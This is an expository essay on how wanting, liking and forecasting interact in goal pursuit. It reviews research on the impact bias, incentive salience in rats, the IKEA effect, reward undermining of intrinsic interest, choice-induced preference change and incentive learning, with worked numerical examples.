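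The reason to pursue a goal depends on the difference between getting it and not getting it, so the study bears indirectly on wanting, even though it doesn't show that people who got tenure disliked it. Suppose an assistant professor expects to be at 6 on a seven-point scale with tenure and at 3 without it, and the true figures are 6 and 5. She forecasts the product correctly, but she thinks tenure will add 3 points when it will add only 1. She may give up evenings and holidays for a goal that doesn't justify the sacrifice.

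One reason for caution about the result is that different people made the predictions and reported the outcomes, so the study compares groups, not each person's prediction with their own later experience. Another is that academics still unhappy about being refused tenure may have been less willing to answer a questionnaire from their old university.

Linda Levine and colleagues raised a more general objection in "Accuracy and Artifact" (2012). Researchers usually ask people how happy they will be in general after some event. Later they ask the same people, or others like them, how happy they are in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues argued that when the forecasting question mentions an event such as tenure, people misread it and predict how they will feel *about* tenure instead of how happy they will be in general.

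The difference can be large. Suppose Mara's new table will give her a feeling of +4 whenever she thinks about it, and she will think about it for a tenth of her waking time. The table then adds about 0.4 to her average mood. If she answers 4 to the forecasting question, she has correctly predicted her feelings about the table, but her answer will seem ten times too high if researchers compare it with a 0.4 increase in a later survey of her general mood.

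Levine and colleagues tested this in one study of an election result and another of an exam grade. They asked participants to predict, and later report, both their feelings about the event and their feelings in general. Participants accurately predicted how intense their feelings about the event would be, but overestimated the intensity of their general feelings, which they later reported without reference to the event. In further studies, most people did misinterpret the general question, and explaining it more clearly reduced the error.

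The *impact bias* is the tendency to overestimate how much an event will affect one's feelings. Timothy Wilson and Gilbert replied in "The Impact Bias Is Alive and Well" (2013) that the critics had omitted contrary evidence and misclassified studies in their literature review. Levine and colleagues answered that people can overestimate an event's effect on their general happiness while accurately predicting how they will feel about the event itself.

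If that is right, the tenure study is weak evidence that people misjudge the product, because it measured general happiness. But general happiness still matters to somebody choosing a goal. Ines wants to know whether she will like being head and whether her life will be better. She could judge the job correctly and still be wrong about her life, because she forgets how little of it she will spend thinking about her title.

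### What the description left out

Wilson and colleagues studied that last error in 2000 under the name *focalism*, the tendency to think about one future event and ignore everything else that will be going on. They asked American college football fans how long the result of a game would affect their happiness. Fans who first estimated how much time they would spend on other activities in the days afterwards made more moderate predictions, which partly corrected the error.

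People can also overlook parts of the product itself. David Schkade and Kahneman asked students in the American Midwest and in southern California how satisfied they were with their lives, and found no difference between the regions. But students asked about someone similar to themselves expected that person to be more satisfied in California, largely because of the climate and cultural opportunities. A Midwesterner who moves there for the sunshine will also have the rent, commute and ordinary worries that are easy to leave out when imagining life in California.

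As with Mara's table, a fuller description can correct an omission, but correcting a wrong forecast requires a trial or asking similar people who have done the job. In the football study, the researchers reduced the fans' error without telling them anything new about themselves. This suggests that at least some of the errors people seem to make about their own feelings come from incomplete descriptions.

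### Wanting without expecting to like

A person can pursue something she won't like without making either kind of mistake. The philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a mild case in *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft that overlaps heavily with an earlier paper by Richard Holton and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge. Carruthers plays solitaire on breaks during long days of writing. He decides the next round will be his last, loses it, and finds himself playing another, although he is bored and expects to enjoy neither the game nor a win. Some people with addictions experience a far worse version of this, a powerful urge to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy.

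This could be mere habit, but Carruthers gives two reasons to doubt that habit explains all of it. First, habits are usually easy to interrupt once you notice them, and stopping one rarely upsets anybody, but an addict who can't get the drug may become desperate. Second, an addict will plan elaborately and use unfamiliar means. Someone who normally injects a drug will snort it if that is the only option, so her goal is the drug rather than a particular way of taking it. Carruthers concludes that there are two ways of acquiring a goal. A person can imagine an outcome and respond to it as good, or the brain's reward system can produce the goal directly, without any such response.

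Berridge and his colleagues call the second kind of motivation *incentive salience*. It is a pull towards a reward or a *cue*, which is a sight, sound or smell that the animal has learned to associate with the reward. They often write it as "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from the deliberate wanting of someone who thinks an outcome will be good. The two usually occur together, and incentive salience then adds urgency to a goal the person already endorses.

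The idea grew out of older work on appetite. According to Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that this power varies with the state of the body. When you are hungry, food is more pleasant and the smell of a bakery is more tempting.

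### A model of sudden wanting

Standard learning models in this field explain a cue's value by past experience. Each time the cue appears and the reward follows, the animal compares what it got with what it expected and adjusts its estimate by part of the difference. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, keep this learned value but add a factor κ (the Greek letter kappa) for the current state of the body and brain. Let r be the learned reward tied to a cue, V′ the learned value of whatever comes after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The cue's incentive salience W takes one of two forms:

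W = κr + γV′, when the state makes a reward stronger or weaker

W = r + log κ + γV′, when the state can turn something bad into something good, or the reverse

When κ is 1, both formulas give the ordinary learned value r + γV′. κ is above 1 in states such as hunger and below 1 in states such as having just eaten. Each appetite has its own κ, so a lack of salt makes cues for salt more attractive without affecting cues for sugar.

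Suppose a rat associates a cue with a disgustingly salty taste, with r = −1.3 and nothing of value to follow. In the rat's normal state, W = −1.3, and it avoids the cue. If its body runs short of sodium and κ rises to 5, W becomes −1.3 + ln 5 ≈ 0.31, and the cue attracts the rat. If κ rises only to 2, W is −1.3 + ln 2 ≈ −0.61, and the rat still avoids the cue, though less strongly. The multiplicative formula can't describe the reversal, because it gives 5 × −1.3 = −6.5, which would make the cue more repulsive.

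A model with learning alone predicts that the rat will start to approach the cue only after several tastes of the salt, whereas the κ model predicts that it will approach at once. Suppose tasting the salt would now be worth +1.3 to the rat. With learning alone, its old estimate of −1.3 won't change until it tastes the salt. At the learning speed that Zhang and colleagues use in their simulations, the estimate would then be about −0.56 after one taste, −0.03 after two and +0.34 after three.

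### The rats and the Dead Sea

Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this prediction in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*. They used a solution of 9 per cent sodium chloride, about three times as salty as seawater. Rats will not normally drink anything that salty, so they fitted 12 rats with small tubes that delivered the solution straight into the mouth.

The rats then learned what three metal levers signaled. When one lever slid out of the wall, accompanied by a particular sound, a squirt of the salty solution followed. A lever on the opposite wall, with another sound, preceded a squirt of sugar water. No liquid followed the third lever. The liquids came regardless of what the rats did. The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

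After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats two injections one night, a diuretic and a hormone, which together mimic the signals of severe sodium shortage. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so the rats had never been in this state. The next day the experimenters presented the levers without any liquid.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. They sniffed, grasped and nibbled the lever within seconds, and afterwards they all stayed within 8 centimetres of it. One rat went to where the lever would appear before it had come out. The rats' behaviour towards the sugar lever didn't change, and they continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing, so they had not just become more active or more interested in levers. Several days later, once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever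 became partly repulsive again, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

The experiment separates wanting from memory, because the rats had only bad memories of the product and still pursued its cue. They could not have learned this new attraction to the cue from rewards, because they had received none in that state.

The rats in this experiment wanted the salt and then liked it, so they are not an example of wanting something and then disliking it. Later on the same day, the experimenters gave the rats the salty solution again and filmed their faces. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at tastes they like, and gape at tastes they dislike. Positive reactions to the salt were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, while reactions of disgust fell by more than half. Over 80 per cent of the rats had already made some positive faces at the lever, before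 any salt arrived. Their wanting matched experienced utility rather than remembered utility.

Zhang and colleagues had already acknowledged this limitation in an earlier salt experiment, and they rely on drug studies to separate wanting from liking. In one type of study, rats learn to press a lever for sugar and separately learn that a cue predicts sugar. When the cue comes on, they press in a burst. Amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, made these bursts larger but did not increase pressing between cues. In related work, amphetamine and earlier heavy doses of it strengthened responses to cues for sugar without increasing the signs that rats liked the sugar.

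One of these experiments used two cues in a row, followed by sugar. Suppose the sugar is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The early cue is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the late cue, which comes immediately before the sugar, is worth 10. If a drug doubles κ, the model predicts that the late cue's value will rise to 20 while the early cue's stays at 9, because κ multiplies only the reward closest to the cue. Recordings from neurons in the ventral pallidum, another part of the reward system, fitted this pattern. In normal rats, the neurons responded most to the early cue, which gives the most new information about the sugar. After amphetamine or heavy earlier exposure to it, the strongest response shifted towards the late cue, starting the first time that cue was presented, while the response to the sugar stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that this interpretation assumes wanting peaks at the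 late cue. The rats' behaviour supports that assumption, since they poked their noses into the sugar dish much more often during the late cue.

### Is desire a prediction of gain?

Berridge (2023) concludes from such work that desires and predictions of gain depend on different brain mechanisms and can separate completely. He therefore rejects the view that desire is nothing more than a prediction of gain, which some theorists hold because the two usually match closely. His two laboratory examples are animals that want what they remember as disgusting, as in the salt experiment, and animals that want what they can predict will hurt. Warlow and Berridge (2021) report an example of the second kind in *Incentive motivation*, where stimulating the central amygdala, a brain region, can attract rats to a rod that gives them electric shocks.

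The salt experiment is the weaker of the two examples because we can't ask the rats what taste they predicted. They remembered the salt as disgusting, but a rat that knew the lever signalled saltiness, and whose bodily state made saltiness attractive, might have correctly predicted a pleasant taste. The rats' positive facial expressions at the lever fit this reading. Zhang and colleagues concede that a planning system that recalculates an outcome's value before experiencing it could in principle produce the same behaviour. But they argue that such a system should keep its new estimate as long as the bodily state lasts, whereas wanting triggered by a cue rises sharply when the cue appears and fades when it goes.

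Robinson and Berridge mention another reason to think that deliberate prediction was not responsible. In some earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats did not perform an action that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt while deprived. Those rats seem to have relied on their memory of salt as unpleasant. If rats could easily work out that salt would now taste good, they should have used that knowledge to choose actions as well as to approach a cue.

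The shock rod doesn't raise this difficulty about prediction, because the stimulation doesn't make the body need electric shocks the way it can need salt. If a rat has learned that the rod hurts and still goes back to it, its attraction to the rod is hard to describe as a prediction of pleasure.

A defender of the predictive view can reply that the brain makes more than one kind of prediction. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* holds that to desire something is "to expect (in a certain way)" that it will be rewarding, and identifies this expectation with the reward system's readiness to respond to cues. On this theory, a monkey desires juice if its reward system responds to signs that juice is coming. An addict who says that the next dose will be no fun may still expect reward in this sense, because her reward system responds strongly to the sight of a syringe. This reply accommodates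 Berridge's examples, but only by separating the expectation that determines what she pursues from her forecast of how much she will like it.

### Rolls's single reward value

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls rejects the sharp division between wanting and liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) defines motivation as the state in which an animal acts to obtain a reward it anticipates, and emotion as the state it is in when the reward arrives or fails to arrive. The same genes and brain systems specify what counts as a reward in both cases, so wanting and liking are normally responses to the same value at different times. They may still differ in strength. A rat may do little to get a food it likes very much if the chance of success is small, but multiplying a single value by that probability is enough to explain this.

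Rolls can easily explain the salt experiment. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) includes a table of natural rewards and punishers, which lists the taste of salt as a reward during salt deficiency. When the rats ran short of sodium, the value of salt rose, which increased both their attraction to the lever and their enjoyment of the taste. This explanation fits the data at least as well as Berridge's, because wanting and liking did rise together.

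Rolls has two explanations for cases in which an animal seems to want something it doesn't like. One is habit. Early in training, a rat that has eaten its fill stops working for food. After long training it may continue, because the sight of the lever now triggers the response directly, regardless of the food's value. The other is classical conditioning, the kind of learning by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell. Rolls treats incentive salience as approach behaviour of this type. A rat that nibbles a lever because the lever has preceded sugar is responding to a signal and needn't have a goal. For Rolls, neither case shows a *goal* that the animal wants and doesn't like.

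The two sides disagree partly about what "reward" means. Rolls defines a reward as anything for which an animal will work. By that definition, a shock rod is a reward if a rat works to reach it, and no experiment could find an animal working for something that is not a reward. To test his view, researchers need a measure of liking that doesn't depend on how hard the animal works. The faces rats make in response to tastes are one such measure, though an imperfect one. Human infants born without most of the cortex make similar faces, so these may be reflexes and not reliable signs of everything Rolls means by reward value.

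Brain imaging of people has not settled the question either. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* compared pictures of food that predicted juice with similar pictures that predicted nothing. The nucleus accumbens responded selectively to the predictive pictures, and more strongly than it did to erotic or gruesome images. After the outcome, activity was greatest in a different region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Berridge would expect separate regions for wanting and liking, but Rolls also distinguishes an anticipated reward from a received one. The signal during anticipation also depended on what the picture predicted, as it should on the predictive view.

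A more decisive experiment would have to exclude both of Rolls's explanations, habit and conditioned approach. Researchers would raise an animal's motivation for an outcome that it reliably dislikes, using a measure other than effort to establish the dislike. They would then let it produce the outcome through a new and arbitrary action, such as pulling a chain in another part of the cage. Pulling the chain couldn't be a habit, because the action is new, or conditioned approach, because the chain is far from the outcome and its cue. If the animal learned to pull the chain, and stopped once pulling no longer produced the outcome, it would have a goal whose product it disliked, and a single reward value could not explain its behaviour. If wanting without liking repeatedly appeared only in approach to cues and in overtrained responses, Rolls's view would look more plausible.

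The evidence from rats falls between these possibilities. Amphetamine makes rats press a lever more for sugar without making them like it more, which counts against Rolls because lever pressing is an action and not mere approach. But the increase appears only while the cue is present, and the rats like sugar anyway. When rats are attracted to a shock rod, the product is clearly unpleasant, but attraction to an object could still be conditioned approach. Human addicts who plan new ways to get a drug they expect not to enjoy would be the best evidence for Berridge, if their reports of what they expect are accurate.

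### Liking as an early estimate

Both sides treat liking as the point at which the agent finds out what the product is worth. The computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed in 2022 that liking is itself an early, revisable estimate of a thing's long-run worth. An animal that eats fruit gets the nutritional benefit much later, after it has done many other things, so it can't easily tell which action helped. A pleasant taste gives it a provisional estimate of the fruit's worth straight away.

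Dayan bases the proposal on a technique from reinforcement learning called *potential-based shaping*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is, and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward when it moves from s to s′. With no discounting (γ = 1), the bonuses along any path add up to the Φ of the last state minus the Φ of the first, since everything in between cancels. If both are zero, the bonuses speed up learning without changing the total reward.

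Suppose a sugary drink is worth 8 to the body and its taste produces an estimate of 6. The animal gets +6 at the first sip. Later the real 8 arrives and replaces the estimate, for a total of 6 − 6 + 8 = 8. An artificially sweetened drink tastes the same but has no nutritional value, so its total is 6 − 6 + 0 = 0. The animal does like the second drink, but in the long run it has no reason to want it.

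On this proposal, the experienced utility of a product when the agent first tries it is a poor guide to how the agent will eventually judge it. Ines might enjoy her first month as head, with its congratulations and larger office, exactly as much as she had forecast, and come to dislike the job only when its longer-term consequences arrived.

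## How judging one part changes the judgement of the others

An agent's judgement of one part of an undertaking can change her judgement of another. If Ines comes to dislike being head of department, she may start to think the committee work that won her the job was wasted. Or she may decide that the job must be good because it was worth three years of effort.

Some of these changes come from ordinary reasoning. If Mara no longer needs a table, she has less reason to saw boards, as the one-number model predicts. Psychologists have also studied changes the model doesn't predict. For example, a method can stay attractive after its goal is gone, and a product can gain value from work that left no trace on it. The evidence is much better for some of these links than for others.

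### Feelings that pass from a goal to its methods

In "A theory of goal-systems" (2002), Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues proposed a theory of motivation in which memory links goals and means in a network, so thinking of a goal brings its means to mind. Fishbach, Shah and Kruglanski applied this to feelings in "Emotional Transfer in Goal Systems" (2004). They argued that some of the feeling attached to a goal passes to its means, and that more passes when the two are more strongly associated. For example, someone who loves visiting her grandmother may grow fond of the long bus ride there.

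Suppose Mara feels +8 about evenings with friends, cooking is her only way to have them, and half of that feeling passes to cooking. Cooking then gains 4 points on top of what she thinks of it in itself. If she starts to hold card evenings as well, the link to cooking should weaken, according to the theory, because two means now serve the same goal. If only a quarter of the feeling now passes to cooking, it gains 2 points instead of 4, even though it brings her friends round as reliably as before.

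Fishbach and colleagues reported results that fit the theory, but ordinary instrumental reasoning would produce much the same results. People have reason to value a method more when it is closely connected to something they want, and Mara needs cooking less once she has card evenings. To isolate a transfer of feeling, researchers would have to strengthen the association between the method and the goal without changing anyone's beliefs about how well the method works.

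Transferred feeling may also fail to affect what people do. *Means-to-goals affective transference*, a thesis on the theory, tested whether good feeling would transfer from one means to a goal and then to another means. If it did, participants who had written a positive email to a loved one would be more willing to give that person a gift. Instead, they were less likely to give the gift and more likely to keep it for themselves. The thesis attributes this to competition between means to the same goal. A simpler explanation is that people who had just sent a kind email felt they had done enough.

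Disliking a method might make it look more effective. Klein (2011), in *The Augmentation Effect*, suggests that when a means serves one goal but damages others, people may infer from the damage that it serves the first goal especially well. Suppose a diet has a 50 per cent chance of a result worth 60 to the dieter, but spoils her dinners, a loss of 20. It is worth 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 10. If she infers from the spoiled dinners that the diet has a 90 per cent chance of working, she will value it at 0.9 × 60 − 20 = 34. The one-number model treats a method's harm and its chance of success as separate facts, but here her estimate of the chance of success depends on the harm.

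### Methods that turn into goals

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He also accepted that misers desire money for its own sake and good people desire virtue for its own sake, which seems to contradict his claim. He wrote that people first want money for what it buys, but after long associating it with those things they come to want the money itself, and having it becomes part of their happiness. He thought the love of virtue can grow in the same way, with better effects on everyone else.

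The psychologist Gordon Allport made this into a general theory of adult motives in "The Functional Autonomy of Motives" (1937). A motive has *functional autonomy* when it continues without the need that first produced it. One of Allport's examples is a former sailor who went to sea to earn a living and came to love it. He is now a rich banker who still longs for the sea, and since he no longer needs a sailor's wages, that need explains how his longing began but not why it continues.

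Examples like this can't rule out that the method still serves some other goal. The banker may miss his shipmates, or being young. Allport's theory also needs to explain why only some methods become ends. People fill in tax returns every year for decades, but very few come to value doing it for its own sake.

In some experiments, people pursue a means at the expense of its purpose. Hsee and colleagues (2003), in *Medium Maximization*, define a *medium* as a token, such as points or money, that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. In one study, students could work for six minutes to earn vanilla ice cream or for seven to earn pistachio. Most took the shorter task. Other students faced the same choice with points added. The short task earned 60 points, which could be traded for vanilla, and the long task earned 100, which could be traded for pistachio. Most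 of these students took the longer task, but when the researchers asked which flavour they preferred, most said vanilla.

Hsee and colleagues identify three ways in which a medium can mislead:

- *An illusion of advantage.* One option pays more points but leads to nothing better, as with the pistachio.
- *An illusion of certainty.* An option pays a guaranteed number of points, but the points buy only a chance of a prize.
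- *An illusion of linearity.* Each extra hour of work earns the same number of points, but each extra point buys less than the one before.

Money can have a similar effect. Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite evidence that people respond to changes in the face value of prices and wages even when the real value stays the same.

The ice cream study gives Mill only limited support. The students could say which flavour they liked when asked, so they seem to have stopped thinking about the ice cream for a few minutes rather than come to value points for their own sake. Some may also have assumed that pistachio was better because it required more points. A stricter test would offer points that can't be exchanged for anything and check whether people still worked longer for them. Even then, a student who collects points for an afternoon is very different from a miser who has hoarded money for forty years.

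### Rewards that make an activity less attractive

A method can also become less attractive when somebody attaches a reward to it. Mid-twentieth-century behaviourists explained the behaviour of animals and people by the rewards that followed it, but play and exploration seemed to need no reward. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), which looks back at the first experiments on this subject, calls activities *intrinsically motivated* when people do them out of interest, enjoyment or curiosity. The experiments tested whether paying people for such an activity would increase or reduce their interest in it.

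Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in "Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward" (1973). They chose 51 nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens and assigned them to three groups. An experimenter promised the first group a "Good Player" certificate with a ribbon for drawing some pictures. Children in the second group drew without any promise and then received the same certificate as a surprise. The third group drew and got no certificate. One to two weeks later, teachers put the pens out again during free play, and observers recorded how much of the time each child spent drawing:

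| Group | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected certificate | 8.6% |
| Surprise certificate | 18.1% |
| No certificate | 16.7% |

The children who had drawn for a promised certificate now drew about half as much as the others. Judges who didn't know which group had drawn each picture also rated these children's earlier pictures as worse.

Lepper and colleagues attributed the result to how children explain their own behaviour to themselves. A child who draws for a certificate concludes that she draws to get certificates, and so has less reason to draw when no certificate is offered. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed instead that people lose interest in an activity when a reward makes them feel controlled. Both explanations predict that a surprise certificate will not reduce children's interest in drawing, because no child could have been drawing to get it.

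Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 experiments in a 1999 meta-analysis. On average, people rewarded for taking part in an activity later chose to do it less than unrewarded people did, by 0.40 standard deviations. The reduction was 0.36 when the reward was for completing the activity and 0.28 when it was for doing it well. Praise increased how much people later chose to do the activity by 0.33. Rewards had smaller effects on how interested people said they were, reducing it by 0.15 when given for taking part and 0.17 when given for completing.

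Cameron, Banko and Pierce disagreed with Deci and colleagues in "Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation: The Myth Continues" (2001). They found that rewards increased engagement with dull tasks, and that rewards tied to how well people performed either increased engagement or made no difference. Part of the dispute is about which tasks to count. Deci and colleagues concentrated on interesting activities, because a reward can't reduce interest that people don't have. If a reward lowers interest by 0.4 in enjoyable tasks and raises it by 0.2 in dull ones, the average effect across an equal mixture is −0.1, which isn't accurate for either kind of task.

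The two sides agree about cases like the drawing study. Cameron and colleagues also found that interest fell when the task was enjoyable and the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance. If a friend offers Mara 20 dollars for every weekend she spends on her table, however much she gets done, both sides should expect her to enjoy joinery a little less once the payments stop. They would disagree about whether a prize for the best joint would have the same effect.

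### Work that raises the value of the product

In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women go through an embarrassing initiation before joining a discussion group. Others had a mild initiation or none. All then heard the same dull discussion, and the women who had the embarrassing initiation rated it most highly. Aronson and Mills attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. A woman who thinks "I suffered to get in" and "this group is boring" can feel better by deciding that the group isn't so boring.

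In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) asked whether work also raises the value of things people make. In their first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected a pre-assembled one. Each student then bid on the box. The experimenters drew a price at random, and any student who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Under this rule, it is best to bid exactly what the box is worth to you. If it is worth 80 cents and you bid 60, you miss the chance to buy it for 70, and if you bid a dollar, you may have to pay 90 cents.

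Students who had built the box bid an average of 78 cents for it, compared with 48 cents from those who had only inspected it. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.50 for the inspectors. The boxes were plain and identical, so the builders weren't paying for a design of their own.

In a second experiment, people folded a paper frog or crane from instructions. They bid 23 cents on average for their own work, while other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces. Bids for origami made by experienced folders averaged 27 cents, which was not reliably more than the novices bid for their own. Another 14 students bid 19 cents for their own cranes and guessed that other students would bid 21, so they seem to have thought the cranes really were worth that much.

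Norton and colleagues then tested whether the work has to succeed. Pairs of students received small Lego sets. Some got theirs already built, some built them, and some built them and took them apart again. Each student then bid for both sets in the pair, knowing that the highest bidder for each would get it:

| | Own set | Partner's set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already built | $0.32 | $0.26 | $0.06 |
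| Built | $0.84 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Built, then taken apart | $0.43 | $0.29 | $0.14 |

Only the students who built a set and left it assembled bid reliably more for their own set than for their partner's. Those who built a set and then took it apart had done more work and handled the pieces for longer, so neither effort alone nor touch alone can explain the difference. In the last experiment, students who finished a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps early bid $0.59.

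These experiments are small, and the amounts bid vary widely. The last one had 39 participants, and its builders bid nearly twice as much as those in the first experiment did for a similar box. But work by other researchers also supports the effect, including *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017). *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect* found that British and Indian children raised their valuation of a monster they had built by 1.06 points on average, but did not reliably change their valuation of an identical monster they hadn't built (−0.27). The effect was similar in both countries and whether children built alone or together.

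Making something doesn't always lead people to value it more. In *MyPortfolio*, Brunner, Gamm and Mill (2022) report an experiment whose plan they registered before collecting data. People who built their own financial portfolio felt more attached to it, but they didn't value it more highly or trade it differently. One possible reason is that a portfolio's worth is mostly financial, while the owner of a paper frog can largely decide what it is worth.

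Researchers also disagree about the cause. Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, describes three possible causes, which are effort, pride in having succeeded, and a feeling of ownership. The 2017 replication supports ownership, but Pelled also cites a study of children that counted against it. Any of the three may require only that people believe they made the thing. *How beliefs about self-creation inflate value in the human brain* found that people valued items more when they believed they had created them, even when they were wrong. Effort alone can't easily explain this, because people who falsely remember making a thing never put in the work. Norton and colleagues also cite evidence that rats and starlings prefer food sources that require effort, so unless these animals experience dissonance, it can't be necessary for every link between effort and value.

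The way a person chooses a product, like the way she makes it, can affect how much she values it. Higgins, Idson and colleagues (2003), in *Transfer of Value from Fit*, asked people to choose a coffee mug either eagerly, by thinking about what they would gain, or vigilantly, by thinking about what they would lose. People put a higher price on the same mug when the way they chose it suited their usual outlook. Neither good mood nor a belief that the strategy was easier or more effective explained the difference. Higgins and colleagues concluded that people mistook a feeling that came from the method for a quality of the mug.

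### Does choosing something make you like it more?

Jack Brehm published the first experiment on this question in 1956. Women rated several household products, chose one of two to take home, and then rated all the products again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this widening gap the *spreading of alternatives* and, according to Lee and Holyoak (2023), have usually explained it by dissonance. On this account, someone who chooses a toaster over a lamp she liked about as much feels better if she decides the toaster was clearly superior.

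In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that this design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change. A single rating measures someone's preferences imperfectly, and her choice gives further information about them.

Suppose every product is really worth either 4 or 6 to a shopper, equally often, and each of her ratings is off by 1, as often too high as too low. A product worth 4 then gets a 3 or a 5, and a product worth 6 gets a 5 or a 7. She rates a toaster and a lamp at 5 each, so either could be worth 4 or 6. She then picks whichever is worth more to her, or tosses a coin if they are equal. The four cases are equally likely:

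| Worth of toaster | Worth of lamp | Worth of the one she picks | Worth of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| | **Average** | **5.5** | **4.5** |

Her errors cancel out on average, so she will give the chosen product a mean second rating of 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. She first rated both products 5, so the gap between her ratings has grown by one point, although the worth of each product to her has not changed.

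The effect doesn't always occur. If she had first rated the toaster at 7 and the lamp at 5, the average spread would be zero. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's general theorem is incorrect as stated, although a more limited version holds. The original experiments are still poor evidence that choosing changes preferences, because their design can produce spreading without any such change.

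One remedy is a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. In the example, this group would also show a spread of 1, because the choice still reveals which product was worth more. If people who choose after the first rating but before the second show a spread of 1.3, then choosing caused 0.3 of it. Chen and Risen had people rate twice before choosing and found spreading that the choice could not have caused.

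Another remedy is to prevent preferences from guiding the choice. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot and colleagues (2010) asked people to rate holiday destinations, choose between two of them without seeing which was which, and then rate them again. These blind choices changed the ratings, but a choice made by a computer did not. Johansson and colleagues (2013) asked people to choose between photographs of faces and sometimes handed them the rejected face as if it were the one they had picked. After a swap, people more often chose the face they had first rejected when they chose again.

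Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined more than 40 studies that avoid the flaw and found that choosing had an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choice seems to change ratings, though by less than the old experiments suggested. The effect may not extend to every kind of option. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk, which found no support for an effect of merely choosing. A lottery may be harder to reinterpret than a holiday, since its description already lists everything that matters about it.

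Dissonance may also be the wrong explanation. In 2024, a project led by David Vaidis repeated another classic dissonance experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote essays arguing against their own views. The experimenters stressed to some that they were free to refuse, and gave others no choice. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Writing such an essay did shift people's attitudes compared with writing on a neutral subject.

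Alternatively, preferences may change while a person is still deciding. When she compares two similar holidays, she notices things she hadn't considered, such as the length of the flight, and takes them into account in her later rating. Her rating can then change because her description of the product is more complete, without her rationalising anything. This can't explain the blind choices, though, because people who don't know what they are choosing between have nothing to compare.

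### What an animal must taste before it changes its goal

A product can also change the goal that led to it. If Ines dislikes being head, she probably won't apply to run another department. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine studied a less obvious case, in which an animal's body changes while the product stays the same.

In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets, then tested them when they were less hungry. No pellets came during the test, so the rats could not learn anything new from the results of pressing. The study confirmed that the reduction in hunger had no detectable effect on pressing unless the rats had already eaten the pellets when less hungry. Balleine found the same pattern when hunger increased. Rats trained without hunger worked harder when hungry only if they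 had already eaten the pellets while hungry.

Dickinson and Balleine use the term *incentive learning* for the process by which an animal assigns a value to an outcome by consuming it in a particular bodily state, then uses that value when deciding whether to work for the outcome in that state again. Suppose a rat that presses a lever for pellets has learned that they are worth 10 when it is hungry, but has never eaten them when full. When it is full, it will still press as if they were worth 10. If it then eats a few pellets while full and finds them worth only 2, it will press less the next time it is full, even though pressing the lever has never led to a disappointing result.

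The finding seems to conflict with the salt experiment, in which rats approached the lever for salt as soon as they needed it, without tasting it first. The essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* discusses what determines whether an animal revalues an outcome. One important difference is that the salt lever was only a cue, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had learned to produce food by pressing. When an animal's bodily state changes, a cue may become more or less attractive at once, while the animal may not update the value of the goal it works for until it encounters the product again.

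Long training also changes the result. After much more practice, rats that weren't hungry pressed the lever somewhat less than hungry ones, whether or not they had eaten the pellets while not hungry. Some researchers conclude that hunger then acts directly on the habit of pressing, rather than by changing the value of the food. If so, incentive learning applies to actions that an animal still performs for their outcome, but may not apply to those that have become automatic through repetition.

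### How well the evidence supports each link

| Link | Direction of the change | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to method | Good feeling about a goal makes its methods more attractive. | Limited. Ordinary instrumental reasoning predicts much the same. |
| Method to goal | A means comes to count as an end. | Experiments show people briefly losing sight of the product. The evidence for lasting change is mostly anecdotal. |
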